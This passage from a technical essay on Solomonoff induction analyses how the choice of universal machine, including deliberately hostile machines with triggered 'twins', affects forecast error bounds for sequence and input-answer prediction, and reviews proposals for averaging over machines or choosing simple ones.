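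Probabilistic twins can also last longer than deterministic ones. One contradiction eliminates a twin that predicts a definite false bit, whereas a twin that predicts a false probability loses weight only gradually. The following figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from the literature. Suppose a twin swaps the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at every step from its trigger onwards. Each observation then lowers its weight relative to the honest hypothesis by 2.54 bits on average, so cancelling a twenty-bit advantage takes about eight observations. If the twin instead assigns 0.8 where the honest hypothesis assigns 0.9, the average drop is only 0.053 bits per observation, and the forecasts stay nearer to 0.8 than to 0.9 for about 380 steps. The expected extra log loss is still at most twenty bits.

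A designer can use either kind of twin with either kind of program, because programs that print bits can represent the same distributions as programs that output probabilities. The twins are easier to write as programs that output probabilities, but the error budget is the same.

### Three grades of universality

So far, every machine has had a fixed prefix for each machine it imitates. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, a paper mainly about averaging over machines, separates this property from two weaker ones:

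| Grade | What it requires of a machine |
|---|---|
| Surjective | For every string, some input makes the machine print it. |
| Optimal | For every other machine, its prior is at least a positive constant times that machine's prior, on all strings. |
| Universal by adjunction | For every other machine, it has a fixed prefix after which it treats further input as that machine would. |

Each grade includes the ones above it in the table. A fixed prefix of $c$ bits guarantees the constant $2^{-c}$. An optimal machine must give every string positive probability because some other machine does.

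Young proves that the grades are all distinct. A machine that copies its input is surjective, but it gives a run of $n$ zeros a probability of $2^{-n}$. A machine that prints 0s regardless of input gives the same run a probability of 1. No constant bounds the ratio between these probabilities for all $n$, so the copying machine is not optimal.

Young uses a result by Wood and colleagues to show that an optimal machine need not have fixed prefixes. A machine with fixed prefixes can always imitate another machine up to the $n$-th bit and then stop, so its prior must lose some probability at every length. Wood and colleagues prove that the lost fraction is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. A prior that gives each value of the first bit probability one half and applies an ordinary universal prior to the rest dominates every hypothesis. But it loses nothing at the first step, so no machine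 with fixed prefixes can produce it.

A stricter definition of a universal machine would not exclude machines with detours. Wood and colleagues require that a universal machine print nothing unless its input begins with one of the listed prefixes, but Young shows that dropping this requirement does not change the class of priors. The hostile machine $V$ has the highest of the three grades, so a designer can build a detour without lowering the machine's grade.

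### A machine that reads every bit twice

A machine can compute everything computable and still not reach the second grade. Let $D$ read its input in pairs of bits. The pair 00 passes a 0 to an ordinary universal machine $U$, the pair 11 passes a 1, and an unequal pair stops the machine. $D$ can run every program of $U$ if each bit is doubled, but the extra length grows with the length of the program and the number of coin flips it reads. The derivation below is not from the literature, but combines the definitions above with results that Hutter cites.

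A program $p$ that $U$ reads as $|p|$ bits takes $2|p|$ bits on $D$, so

$$M_D(x)=\sum_p 4^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for $x$ on $U$. The shortest of these programs alone contributes $m(x)^2$. None of them is shorter, so each term is at most $m(x)\,2^{-|p|}$. Together these facts give

$$m(x)^2\;\le\;M_D(x)\;\le\;m(x)\,M(x)\;\le\;M(x)^2.$$

On almost every sequence from a computable source $\mu$, both $m(x)$ and $M(x)$ stay within a constant factor of $\mu(x)$, where the constant may depend on the sequence. So $M_D(x)$ stays within a constant factor of $\mu(x)^2$. For $n$ fair coin tosses this is about $4^{-n}$, whereas a machine that copies its input assigns them $2^{-n}$. $D$ is therefore surjective but not optimal, like a machine that can only copy.

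Now let each bit be a 1 with probability 0.9. If the constant factor were the same for both continuations, their weights would stand in the ratio $0.9^2$ to $0.1^2$, or 0.81 to 0.01. The corrected forecast for a 1 would then be

$$\frac{0.81}{0.81+0.01}\approx 0.988.$$

Squared likelihoods alone do not prove this value, because a constant factor can hide a change in the forecast, as happened with the machine that holds back 1s. An *arithmetic decoder* allows a firmer conclusion. This program treats the coin flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It cuts the unit interval into pieces of length 0.9 and 0.1 for the first output bit, cuts each piece in the same proportions for the second, and so on. It prints each bit as soon as the digits determine which piece contains the number.

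The inputs that select a piece of width $w$ correspond to intervals whose lengths are powers of one half. On $D$, the weight of each such input is the square of its interval's length. These squares add up to between $w^2/6$ and $w^2$. The odds in favour of a 1 therefore lie between $81/6$ and $81\times 6$, and the corrected forecast lies between 0.931 and 0.998. The forecast varies within this range as the pieces shift relative to the powers of one half. 0.988 is a rough centre and not a proven limit, but for this decoder the forecast stays above 0.9.

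The bias arises because a probable continuation needs fewer coin flips than an improbable one, and doubling exaggerates the difference. A wasteful program can avoid it. For a source that emits a 1 with probability 3/4, suppose a program reads exactly two flips per output bit and prints a 0 only after 00. Three inputs lead to a 1 and one leads to a 0, all of the same length, so the corrected forecast is 3/4 even on $D$. But this program reads more flips than an economical decoder, so its weight falls behind by more than one bit per observation on average. The economical programs soon dominate the forecast and bias it.

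A distribution mixture avoids this problem because its programs read no coin flips, so doubling affects only their text. The weights become $4^{-|p|}$ instead of $2^{-|p|}$. The definition by Wood and colleagues permits this, since it accepts any positive weights that a program can approximate from below and that sum to at most one. If the source takes 500 bits to describe, the error budget rises from 500 to 1,000 bits, and the forecast still converges to 0.9 with probability 1. The 1,000-bit record from the beginning of this section shows the difference in total loss.

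| Predictor | Approximate log loss on $U$, in bits | With doubled input, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | 569 | 1,138 |
| Sum over bit-printing programs | 569 | 1,138 |
| Distribution mixture | 569 | 669 |

The mixture's extra loss stays at 100 bits however long the record gets. $D$'s corrected forecast of 0.988 loses 0.18 bits more per step than the true probability would, which adds up to about 1,800 bits over 10,000 forecasts and keeps growing without limit. On deterministic data the two kinds of program perform similarly, because doubling then only doubles the bound on total loss.

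The equivalence theorem implies that some bit-printing machine also has the mixture's prior. One such machine requires doubled bits to describe a hypothesis, then reads the coin flips as single bits. Its prefixes have a fixed length, so it reaches the highest grade. Distribution output therefore helps by separating the description of a source from the randomness in the data, which a bit-printing machine with fixed prefixes also does.

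$D$ does not contradict Sterkenburg's theorem about replacing the coins, because the theorem requires a source that never ends. The doubled tape gives $U$ a 0 or a 1 with probability 1/4 each and otherwise ends.

A malicious designer could delay the doubling by building a machine that reads its input normally until the output reaches a trigger, then requires each input bit to appear twice. Its forecasts would match those of $U$ exactly up to the trigger. After that, they would be too extreme on noisy data, with no fixed bound on the total loss. A distribution mixture is immune to this attack because its programs have no coin flips to double.

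### Random sequences on which a universal prior fails

For machines of the highest grade, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, which still allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, asked whether a Martin-Löf random sequence can be one of these exceptions. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* for a source $\mu$ if $M(x)/\mu(x)$ stays below some constant for every prefix $x$ of the sequence. Such a sequence passes every effective statistical test, including the law of large numbers.

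Some universal priors fail on a particular random sequence $\alpha$ of fair coin flips. This sequence is defined bit by bit using a universal prior $M$. The $n$-th bit is 0 if this keeps $M$ of the first $n$ bits at or below $2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. Because $M$ is a semimeasure, its value stays at or below $2^{-n}$ in both cases, so $\alpha$ is random. No program can compute $\alpha$, but a program can approach it from below in dictionary order.

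That is enough to define a harmful hypothesis $\nu$. It gives sequences that come before $\alpha$ in dictionary order the same probability as fair coin tosses would, and gives zero probability to those that come after. Wherever the next bit of $\alpha$ is 0, a 1 would produce a sequence that comes after $\alpha$, so $\nu$ predicts the 0 with certainty. Hutter and Muchnik mix eight parts of $\nu$ with one part of an ordinary universal prior. The mixture is universal, but on $\alpha$ it forever gives the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed fraction of all steps, although the true probability is 1/2.

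The operation is the same as in the attack with a detour, and a share of one ninth corresponds to a detour of only 3.2 bits. The extra log loss on $\alpha$ still stays bounded, because dominance bounds it on every sequence. The overconfident forecasts favour the bit that then occurs, and lower probabilities at other steps offset the gain. The squared errors have an infinite sum, which is possible because their bound holds only on average over the data. Real coin tosses would produce such a sequence with probability zero, so the construction is of little practical use to a malicious designer.

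Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other universal prior converges on all random sequences. They did construct a mixture $W$ that converges on all of them for every computable source, but $W$ is not universal. It combines the computable probability distributions that lose no probability with truncated hypotheses. A truncated hypothesis starts with a total probability above $1-1/n$, loses none of it up to length $n$, and gives every longer string a probability of zero. It drops out once the data are longer than $n$, so only the distributions that lose no probability influence the forecasts in the long run.

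The restriction weakens the bound on the expected total error. With $W$, the bound grows in proportion to the source's position in the list of hypotheses, while with $M$ it grows only with the logarithm of that position. $W$ also doesn't stop the $k$-bit attack, because a twin of a full probability distribution is itself a full probability distribution and so belongs to the same pool. The weights of $W$ at least halve from one place in the list to the next, so a designer who controls the order can put a twin first and its original $k$ places later, which gives the twin an advantage of at least $k$ bits.

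## Programs that read an input and predict only the answer

Many prediction problems consist of inputs paired with answers. For example, someone describes a mushroom, asks whether it is edible, and later finds out. The predictors in the previous sections forecast every bit they receive, so they would have to forecast the descriptions too. A predictor can instead take each input as given and forecast only the answer. This lowers the error budget and prevents one kind of attack, but the predictor is still vulnerable to twins triggered by an unfamiliar input.

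### Two ways to learn from pairs

A *whole-record predictor* treats inputs and answers as one sequence, $x_1y_1x_2y_2\ldots$, and runs programs that print all of it. To forecast the answer to $x_n$, it compares the weights of the programs that continue the record with each possible answer. The predictor discards any program that prints a wrong input, even if all the program's answers were right.

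A *conditional predictor* gives every program the current input, and the program returns a probability for each possible answer. Only the answers affect a program's weight, so failing to predict an input, such as which mushroom will come next, doesn't lower it.

Solomonoff called learning from such pairs *operator induction*, and his 2008 paper gives a solution of each kind. In one, each hypothesis is a probability distribution over complete pairs. The forecast for an answer is the probability of the new input paired with that answer, divided by the total probability of all pairs with that input. In the other, each hypothesis is a function that turns an input into a distribution over answers. He remarked that the first method also captures regularities among the inputs, which seems like more work than necessary. But he thought it depends on the problem which method finds the relevant regularities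 more easily.

### The conditional bound

Let $\nu_j(y\mid x)$ be the probability that hypothesis $j$ gives to answer $y$ on input $x$, and let $w_j$ be its weight. The conditional predictor gives the first $n$ answers the probability

$$\xi(y_1\ldots y_n\mid x_1\ldots x_n)=\sum_j w_j\prod_{i=1}^{n}\nu_j(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Suppose the answers follow a rule $\mu$, which may be probabilistic, and let $K(\mu)$ now be the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$'s answer probabilities from an input. Keeping only the term for that program and taking logarithms gives

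$$-\log_2\xi(y_1\ldots y_n\mid x_1\ldots x_n)\;\le\;-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\mu(y_i\mid x_i)+K(\mu).$$

The left side is the predictor's total log loss on the answers. No probability for an input appears anywhere, so the inequality holds for any inputs, even if they follow no computable pattern or an opponent chooses each one after studying all the earlier forecasts.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem states the result in squared errors. Solomonoff allows answers of any length, each ending in a space symbol, and adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of a 0, a 1 and a space at every position. If the shortest description of the rule is $k$ bits long, the expected total over all answers is less than $k\ln 2$. For a 40-bit rule this limit is 27.7, however many inputs there are. For a deterministic rule, the probabilities given to wrong answers also add up to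 no more than $k\ln 2$, as they do for sequences.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) note in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that the standard bound holds unchanged when every distribution is conditioned on inputs. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), a blog post on how neural networks generalise, proves a version in which all programs have the same fixed length and equal weight. Simple rules still have an advantage, because many programs of that length implement the same short rule. Bushnaq stresses that the proof assumes nothing about how the inputs arise, whereas the statistical theory he compares it with requires inputs drawn independently from the same distribution.

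The choice of machine still affects the budget through $K(\mu)$. If a machine $V$ needs a prefix of $c$ bits to imitate $U$, switching from $U$ to $V$ raises the budget by up to $c$ bits, just as it does for sequences. Solomonoff recommends using this dependence. Someone with prior knowledge can build short codes for useful concepts into the machine, which shortens the rule and reduces the error. A malicious designer can likewise build in short codes for false rules. Bushnaq writes that changing machines typically adds few bits for most machines that people would consider using. This is reasonable for ordinary programming languages, but it doesn't limit how many bits a machine built to mislead could add.

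A whole-record program has to contain or generate the inputs, so a machine can change the weights by making particular inputs take fewer or more bits to print. A conditional program receives the inputs from outside, so how the machine encodes them inside its programs no longer matters. The form in which they arrive can still matter. If someone encrypts every mushroom description with a 500-bit key, the rule has to include the key and the decryption procedure, and the budget rises by a little over 500 bits.

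### Whole records with arbitrary inputs

The standard bound gives no guarantee for a whole-record predictor if no computable source generates the inputs, because no finite program then describes the whole record. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether the predictor still learns the answers. In their simplest example, every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. They proved that Solomonoff's predictor learns this pattern if it uses his correction for lost probability. Without the correction, the probability it gives the repeated bit does not converge to 1 on some sequences. The correction makes no such difference in most other results on Solomonoff prediction.

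The proof relies on the answer rule being computable. A machine can check every program's output and cut it off at the first wrong answer, which turns each wrong continuation into a finished text. As a record grows, the programs that print exactly that record and stop come to have negligible weight compared with all the programs that print it and may continue. So wrong answers eventually get almost no probability. The proof works on any universal machine, but it doesn't show how fast the probability falls.

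In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) derived rates by a different method after finding that Lattimore and colleagues had taken the last step from a private communication for which no public proof seemed to exist. If a $k$-bit program computes the right answer to each input within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the squared errors on the answers is at most of the order of $k^3\log^4 k$, whatever the inputs are. For more general patterns in a sequence, their bound grows like $k^4 2^{2k}$. Ten more bits of program length multiply the exponential factor by about a million but add only ten bits to the conditional budget. It is not known whether a polynomial bound also holds for general patterns.

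The whole-record predictor's total unsquared error has no finite bound. Even if the right answer is always 0, there are arbitrarily long lists of inputs on which the probabilities of a wrong answer add up to at least the order of $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$, where $N$ is the number of inputs. This grows so slowly that it may hardly matter in practice, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that the conditional predictor's total stays below a constant on the same lists. The difference arises because a whole-record program gains weight by predicting the inputs well, regardless of its answers. One can therefore choose inputs that keep adding weight to programs with wrong answers.

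Bauwens and Kuznetsov also give an example where the conditional approach fits the problem better. Learning to tell black-and-white films from colour films should be easy, but a realistic probability distribution over film files would be enormously complex. The whole-record bound on the predictor's error includes that complexity.

### Moving the error budget from inputs to answers

A hostile machine can exploit the complexity of the inputs. The following example uses only the bounds above and the detour, but it is not from the literature.

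Suppose the inputs are a list of 100 random ten-bit strings that repeats forever. Describing the list takes about 1,000 bits, and a 30-bit rule determines whether each answer is yes or no. On an ordinary machine $U$, a program for the whole record therefore takes about 1,030 bits. The designer of the hostile machine $V$ adds ten zeros to this program, so it takes about 1,040 bits on $V$.

The designer also knows the list and stores it inside $V$. If the first ten bits of the random input are not all zeros, $V$ prints the stored inputs in order and fills in each answer with a coin flip. This hostile routine predicts the inputs perfectly and loses one bit per answer, while the honest programs lose ten bits on each of the first 100 inputs. After one pass through the list, the hostile routine's weight is about $2^{-100}$ and the honest weight may be as low as $2^{-1040}$. In that case, since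 each further answer halves the hostile weight, it takes another 940 answers to fall to the level of the honest weight. The predictor's first 1,040 answers are therefore no better than coin flips.

The conditional predictor gives the hostile routine no extra weight for containing the list. The same detour gives a routine that answers by coin flip a ten-bit head start, and the honest rule takes another 30 bits to specify, so the honest rule catches up after 40 answers.

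| Predictor | Loss on inputs, in bits | Maximum loss on answers, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record on $U$ | about 1,000 | about 30 |
| Whole record on $V$ | almost none | about 1,040 |
| Conditional on $U$ | not counted | 30 |
| Conditional on $V$ | not counted | 40 |

If the designer also knows the rule, they can replace the coin flips with correct answers until a trigger, then give a false answer at the trigger. If the trigger comes after the first pass through the list, the whole-record predictor gives the true answer a probability of about $2^{-1040}$, while the conditional predictor gives it at least $2^{-40}$. Both forecasts are equally bad for the person who receives the answer, so the smaller budget helps against many errors but not against a single confident one.

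The designer of $V$ can make the stored list of inputs available only to the hostile routine. If all programs could use the list, as they can use a programming language's libraries, an honest program could copy the inputs from it and apply the correct rule. It would then need only a few dozen bits, and the shift would disappear. Since $V$ is universal, some prefix must let honest programs use the list, but that prefix can consist of the ten zeros followed by the list itself. The prefix is then about 1,010 bits long, so using it saves nothing. The coin flips don't help either, because $V$ copies them straight into the answers and never runs them as a program.

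The size of the possible shift follows from the inequality for a change of machine. Let $I_U$ and $A_U$ be the log losses of $U$'s whole-record predictor on the inputs and on the answers, and let $I_V$ and $A_V$ be the same for $V$. The total on $V$ is at most $k$ bits larger than the total on $U$, where $k$ is the length of the detour, so

$$A_V\;\le\;A_U+k+(I_U-I_V).$$

Every bit that $V$ saves on the inputs becomes available for errors in the answers. In the example this gives $30+10+1{,}000=1{,}040$.

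To save bits on the inputs, the machine must predict them better than $U$ does, so the designer has to know something about them. A published list of exam questions would be enough. A badly chosen machine is very unlikely to do this by accident. If someone draws the 1,000 bits at random after the machine is fixed, the chance that the machine saves 20 or more bits in predicting them is at most one in a million.

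### Triggers in the input

The conditional predictor is still vulnerable to a twin that agrees with the honest rule on all familiar inputs. Suppose it has learned to recognise edible mushrooms from 10,000 labelled examples, none with blue gills. The designer of a machine with a ten-bit detour gives every rule a twin by making the hostile routine run the same programs as $U$ but call every mushroom with blue gills edible. The twins and the originals gave all 10,000 answers the same probabilities, so the odds in favour of the twins are still 1,023 to 1. If blue-gilled mushrooms are poisonous, and $U$'s predictor would have recognised this, then this machine's predictor gives the true answer a probability of about one in a thousand for the first one it sees.

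The designer now needs to know only one false answer for one kind of input, not the list of inputs, the general rule or the date on which a blue-gilled mushroom will appear. The twin also keeps its weight until that kind of input appears, whereas a twin with a fixed date is tested on that date. Anyone who can submit an input can choose when to set off the trigger.

With feedback, a single labelled blue-gilled mushroom removes all the twins. As with dates, the designer can also split the ten bits among about ten features, each causing one coin-flip answer.

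Such errors can also arise without anyone designing them. Bushnaq mentions a model that learns to classify animals from pictures taken outdoors and then receives pictures taken indoors. A rule that only works outdoors might well be shorter than a rule that works everywhere. If the outdoor rule is ten bits shorter and mislabels the first indoor picture, the predictor will probably mislabel it too. As in the switch from algebra to linguistics, the bound limits only the total error across both kinds of picture.

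### What past answers guarantee about future ones

A predictor that has seen 10,000 examples ought to have less left to learn than a new one. Chernov and colleagues turned this expectation into a theorem for sequences, and they say that it causes no problems to add inputs as conditions. Let $x$ be a past of $n$ symbols and $y$ any continuation. Then

$$\log_2\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{M(y\mid x)}\;\le\;K(\mu\mid x)+K(n)+\text{constant},$$

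where $K(\mu\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the source when it has the past as an input. This is the bound behind the earlier example of the repeated image, where one copy of the image already reveals the source.

The constant depends on the universal machine. The proof constructs a new hypothesis that behaves like the universal prior for $n$ steps and then redistributes the weights, so that each source $\nu$ gets a share of $2^{-K(\nu\mid x)}$. The universal prior must already include this hypothesis, with a weight that depends on the length of its program. The program has to specify $n$, which adds the term $K(n)$, and describe the construction, which takes a fixed number of bits on any given machine. On a machine with a detour, that number can include the whole detour. If we measure the complexities on an ordinary machine, the constant must be large enough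 to cover the ten bits of loss that the blue-gill twin can still cause after 10,000 examples.

The term $K(n)$ reflects the predictor's actual behaviour, as a sequence of $n$ zeros followed by ones forever shows. After the zeros, the past in a sense determines the source, because the length of the past gives the point of change. But the predictor still gives the first 1 a probability of only about $2^{-K(n)}$, just as it does for a 0 after a run of ones.

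Chernov and colleagues therefore prove a second bound. It requires that the description of the source still work when the past gets longer, so that the description can't use the length of the past. This requirement allows $K(n)$ to be replaced with a term that measures how atypical the past is of the source. For data that are random with respect to the source, the bound does not grow with the length of the past. The bound also has an additive constant that depends on the machine.

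A bound that covers unusual pasts needs such a term even on a good machine. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads 1,000 times in a row. The predictor now gives another head a probability close to 1, and its expected extra loss on the next toss is roughly $K(1000)/2$ bits. The original bound averages over all possible pasts, so it gives this case almost no weight, because a fair coin produces it with probability only $2^{-1000}$.

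### Answers that nobody checks

The conditional bound counts an answer only if the predictor later learns the true one, and for many forecasts it never does. A laboratory might ask the predictor about 1,000 chemical compounds and test only the one with the best forecast. The test reveals the error if a twin wrongly predicts that a useless compound will work. But if the twin wrongly predicts that the only useful compound will fail, the laboratory never tests that compound and the twin keeps its weight. The predictor's log loss on the tested compounds can be zero even though its most important forecast is false.

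The damage can grow without limit if the predictor stops learning. Suppose that after the 10,000 mushrooms someone fixes the predictor's weights and uses it on a million new ones, of which 1 per cent have blue gills. The twins would cause one confident error with feedback, but they cause 10,000 without it. Each error would add about ten bits of loss, for a total of 100,000 bits, although the bound for the whole rule may have been only 40. This doesn't violate the bound, which assumes feedback after every answer.

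Fixed predictors have a good defence when new inputs resemble the old ones. If all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, the next mushroom in use has the same distribution as the next labelled one. For a deterministic rule with a budget of 40 bits, the expected losses on 10,000 labelled examples total at most 40 bits, so stopping training at a random point among them gives an expected loss of at most 0.004 bits on a new input. The blue gills would almost certainly have appeared in training too. If 1 per cent of the training mushrooms had had them, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 would have been below $10^{-43}$.

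So a fixed predictor is at risk mainly when the inputs change after training. In this case, Bushnaq recommends dropping the assumption of a single distribution. His example is a switch from training data to very different data in use. The bound covers such a switch only if correct labels keep arriving after it. In many applications they stop at that point, because people use a classifier when they don't have the labels.

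Occasional checks restore a finite limit on the expected total loss. Suppose someone checks each answer at random with probability $q$, regardless of the input or the forecast, and the predictor updates only on the checked answers. Suppose also that each hypothesis's predictions depend only on the current input, as in Solomonoff's version. For a deterministic rule, the losses on the checked answers add up to at most $K(\mu)$. Every answer is equally likely to be checked, so the expected loss on all answers is at most $K(\mu)/q$. If $K(\mu)$ is 40 bits and 1 per cent of answers are checked, the limit is 4,000 bits. The blue-gill twins would be ruled out after about 100 blue-gilled mushrooms on average, instead of lasting through all 10,000. For an input that comes up only once, a random check is no help if the person who asked has already eaten the mushroom.

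## Averaging over machines, choosing a simple one, or adding data

The predictors discussed so far run on whichever universal machine someone has chosen. The three main proposals for making that choice harmless are to average over all machines, agree on a simple one, or supply enough data that the choice stops mattering. All three help against an unlucky machine. Against a malicious machine, their success depends mostly on whether the designer moves first or last.

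### Weighting machines by how easily others imitate them

An average over all universal machines needs a weight for each machine, and the weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many machines. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive the weights from the machines themselves, on the principle that unnatural machines are hard to imitate.

His example starts with a string $s$ of a million coin tosses and a simple machine $U$. A bad machine prints $s$ if the first bit of its input is 0, and runs $U$ on the rest of the input if the first bit is 1. The bad machine gives $s$ a probability of about one half, while $U$ gives it about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The bad machine can imitate $U$ with one extra bit, but $U$ needs about a million extra bits to imitate the bad machine, because those bits have to supply $s$.

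Müller turned this asymmetry into a random walk. Feed a universal machine one random bit. Its treatment of the remaining input defines another machine, and the walk moves there. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is still universal, the walk takes that bit. The weight of a machine would be the share of time that a very long walk spends there. Such weights must satisfy

$$\mu(U)=\sum_V \mu(V)\,P_V(U),$$

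where $P_V(U)$ is the probability that one step leads from $V$ to $U$. Müller proved that no such weights exist for the set of all universal machines.

The proof uses an endless chain of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3,\dots$ The machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the input, and otherwise it continues as $M_{i+1}$. Every $M_i$ is therefore universal, with a detour of $i$ zeros. The walk leaves the chain at $M_i$ with probability $2^{-i}$, so the probability that it never leaves is

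$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdots\approx 0.289.$$

The walk can therefore take longer and longer detours. As the number of steps grows, the probability that it is at any particular machine falls to zero.

The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines. Müller's example fixes a string $u$ and a universal machine $U$, and admits only machines that switch to running $U$ as soon as $u$ appears in their input. The version of $U$ in this set has a weight of at least $2^{-|u|}$, which is 1/4 if $u$ has two bits. But someone has to pick $U$, and a hostile machine would get the same large weight if they picked it.

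Müller also gives a more general argument, which he thinks rules out every way of removing the dependence on the machine. Suppose someone encodes the state of a gas as a string. They can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and a computable permutation of strings translates one encoding into the other. Applying this permutation to a machine's output gives another machine, a renamed version of the first. Müller proves that if a set with stationary weights contains the renamed version of each of its machines, then a machine and its renamed version have equal weight, and a string and its translation have equal probability. In the set of all universal machines, each string would therefore have the same probability as infinitely many others, which is impossible unless all the probabilities are zero. If a smaller set works, its renamed version works equally well, so no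 set is uniquely natural.

Twins are a special case of renaming, because flipping bit $t$ of every output is a computable permutation. Suppose a set of machines has stationary weights and contains the flipped version of each member. By Müller's symmetry theorem, the average then gives a string and its flipped version the same probability, so its forecast at step $t$ is exactly one half, whatever came before. An average that favours no encoding therefore can't favour green over grue. We can avoid this result by treating one encoding as natural, but averaging was supposed to replace that kind of choice.

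### A prior over universal machines

Young lets someone choose the weights. His *hierarchical Solomonoff induction* starts with a *hyperprior* $\mathcal H$, which gives every universal machine a positive weight, and averages their universal priors:

$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,M_{U_i}(x).$$

Young proves that the priors obtained in this way are exactly the ordinary universal priors. Each average is an ordinary universal prior because every $M_{U_i}$ is already a weighted mixture of hypotheses, so multiplying out the average gives a single mixture of the same kind.

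Conversely, take any universal prior $\xi$, including a hostile one, and any average $c$ over all the machines. Since $\xi$ gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the pool, it includes $c$ with some weight. Now remove a small part $\delta$ of that weight and scale up the remainder. The result $\xi'$ is still a universal prior, so it belongs to some machine on the list, and

$$\xi=(1-\delta)\,\xi'+\delta\,c.$$

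This is an average over machines that puts nearly all the weight on one of them. The proof also works if the list includes non-universal machines, which is convenient because no program can decide in general whether a machine is universal.

So the problem of choosing a machine becomes the problem of choosing a hyperprior. A malicious designer can give a machine full of twins a weight of $1-2^{-20}$ and divide the rest among all the other machines. Young compares the dependence on the hyperprior to the dependence on the machine. He also concludes that any class of machines with desirable properties must restrict the weights, since arbitrary weights lead back to the full class.

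Averaging still helps when the machines come from different people. Suppose eight organisations each submit a machine, and each machine gets a weight of 1/8. If only one organisation is honest, the average loses at most three bits more than the predictor built on its machine. Now suppose seven are honest, and the eighth's machine has a twin that matches the other predictors until its trigger. If those seven predictors confidently forecast the true bit at the trigger, the average still gives that bit a probability of about 7/8.

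The hostile organisation can make the prediction at the trigger worse if it knows something about the data. Suppose its machine stores ten bits that the other seven have to learn by observation. Its weight relative to each of them then rises by a factor of 1,024 before the trigger, where the average gives the true bit a probability of only 7/1,031, or 0.7 per cent. But the average's total loss exceeds an honest machine's by less than 0.2 bits, because it saves nearly as much on the earlier bits as it loses at the trigger.

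### What fits into a small machine

In practice, people who use these ideas have some familiar programming language in mind. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. A modest version of the problem is to find a set of desirable properties that some universal machine can satisfy together, while an ambitious version is to find the single best machine. Hutter describes Müller's approach to the ambitious version as remarkable.

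The case for simple languages is that the complexities they assign might differ by only a few bits. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) compares several estimates of this difference. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Levin proposed a specific construction in 1977 and thought one version of it might reduce the difference to several tens of bits. John Tromp later designed a very compact language based on combinatory logic, in which a universal program takes 425 bits, but even in that language a basic theorem about the complexity of pairs needs a constant of 1,876 bits. Bauwens and colleagues suggest a rough range of 10,000 to 100,000 bits for ordinary languages, based on the few kilobytes that language interpreters took up on early home computers.

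Differences of this size matter because complexity usually appears in an exponent. Bauwens and colleagues discuss a rule that multiplies an outcome's probability by $2^C$, where $C$ is the outcome's complexity, and treats a very small product as evidence that the outcome wasn't chance. Suppose 1,000 supposedly fair coin tosses produce a record with a complexity of 960 bits. The rule gives $2^{-40}$, which is overwhelming evidence against a fair coin. On a machine that adds 50 bits to the complexity, the same record gives $2^{10}$, which is no evidence against it. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using a specific complexity function as a standard of proof in court.

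Limiting a machine's size does restrict what its designer can hide in it. A description of $n$ bits can pick out one of at most $2^n$ machines, so the designer can build in at most $n$ bits of information about the data. A 425-bit machine is too small to contain Müller's string of a million coin tosses, or the list of 1,000 random bits that made a whole-record predictor's answers useless for so long.

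But a twin needs few extra bits. Even a very long detour takes only a few bits to specify. A trigger at some arbitrary step near $2^{50}$ takes about 50 bits, and a trigger word of eight letters takes 64 bits in a standard text encoding. The flipping routine adds more, depending on the language. If a committee accepted every universal machine within a few hundred bits of the smallest known one, a designer could probably get a twin past it. Accepting only the smallest machine would exclude such twins, provided everyone agrees how to measure size.

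Requiring a machine to have good mathematical properties doesn't exclude twins either. Bauwens and colleagues show how to build a machine on which many theorems have small constants. They reserve ten-bit codes at the start of the input. One code runs an ordinary machine on the rest, which adds at most ten bits to any complexity. Other codes apply useful functions, such as swapping the two halves of a pair, so the result's complexity is at most ten bits more than the original's. The builder can choose a hundred or so of these functions, and one could be "run the ordinary machine and flip bit $t$". If the builder assigns 700 spare codes, out of the 1,024 possible, to this twin, it starts with 700 times the prior weight of the programs behind the ordinary code, and a user who checks only that the constants are small will not notice.

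The stronger objection is that the size of a machine, like the length of the grue program, depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with "copy, but flip bit $t$" as a basic operation, the hostile machine is the small one. One could look for the language that is easiest to describe in all the others, but that leads back to Müller's random walk.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine built to print strings of zeros less often than any others, so that they count as complex. The paper expresses the hope that natural languages form a group whose results nearly agree, which would exclude such constructions. A related method runs all Turing machines with a given number of states and symbols and counts how often each string comes out, so tampering with any one machine would gain little. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and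 Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) defends this method but acknowledges that the number of states and symbols may be an arbitrary choice. The counting is also practical only for short strings.

A language's age may offer better protection than its size. Tromp published his language in 2007, so he couldn't have aimed a trigger at a forecast that someone first requests in 2026, and the language's errors would affect that forecast only by accident. A malicious person could still search old languages for one that happens to err in the right place. However, choosing among a thousand published languages gives them only about ten bits of control, whereas someone who writes a new machine can have as many as they like.

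### Background data

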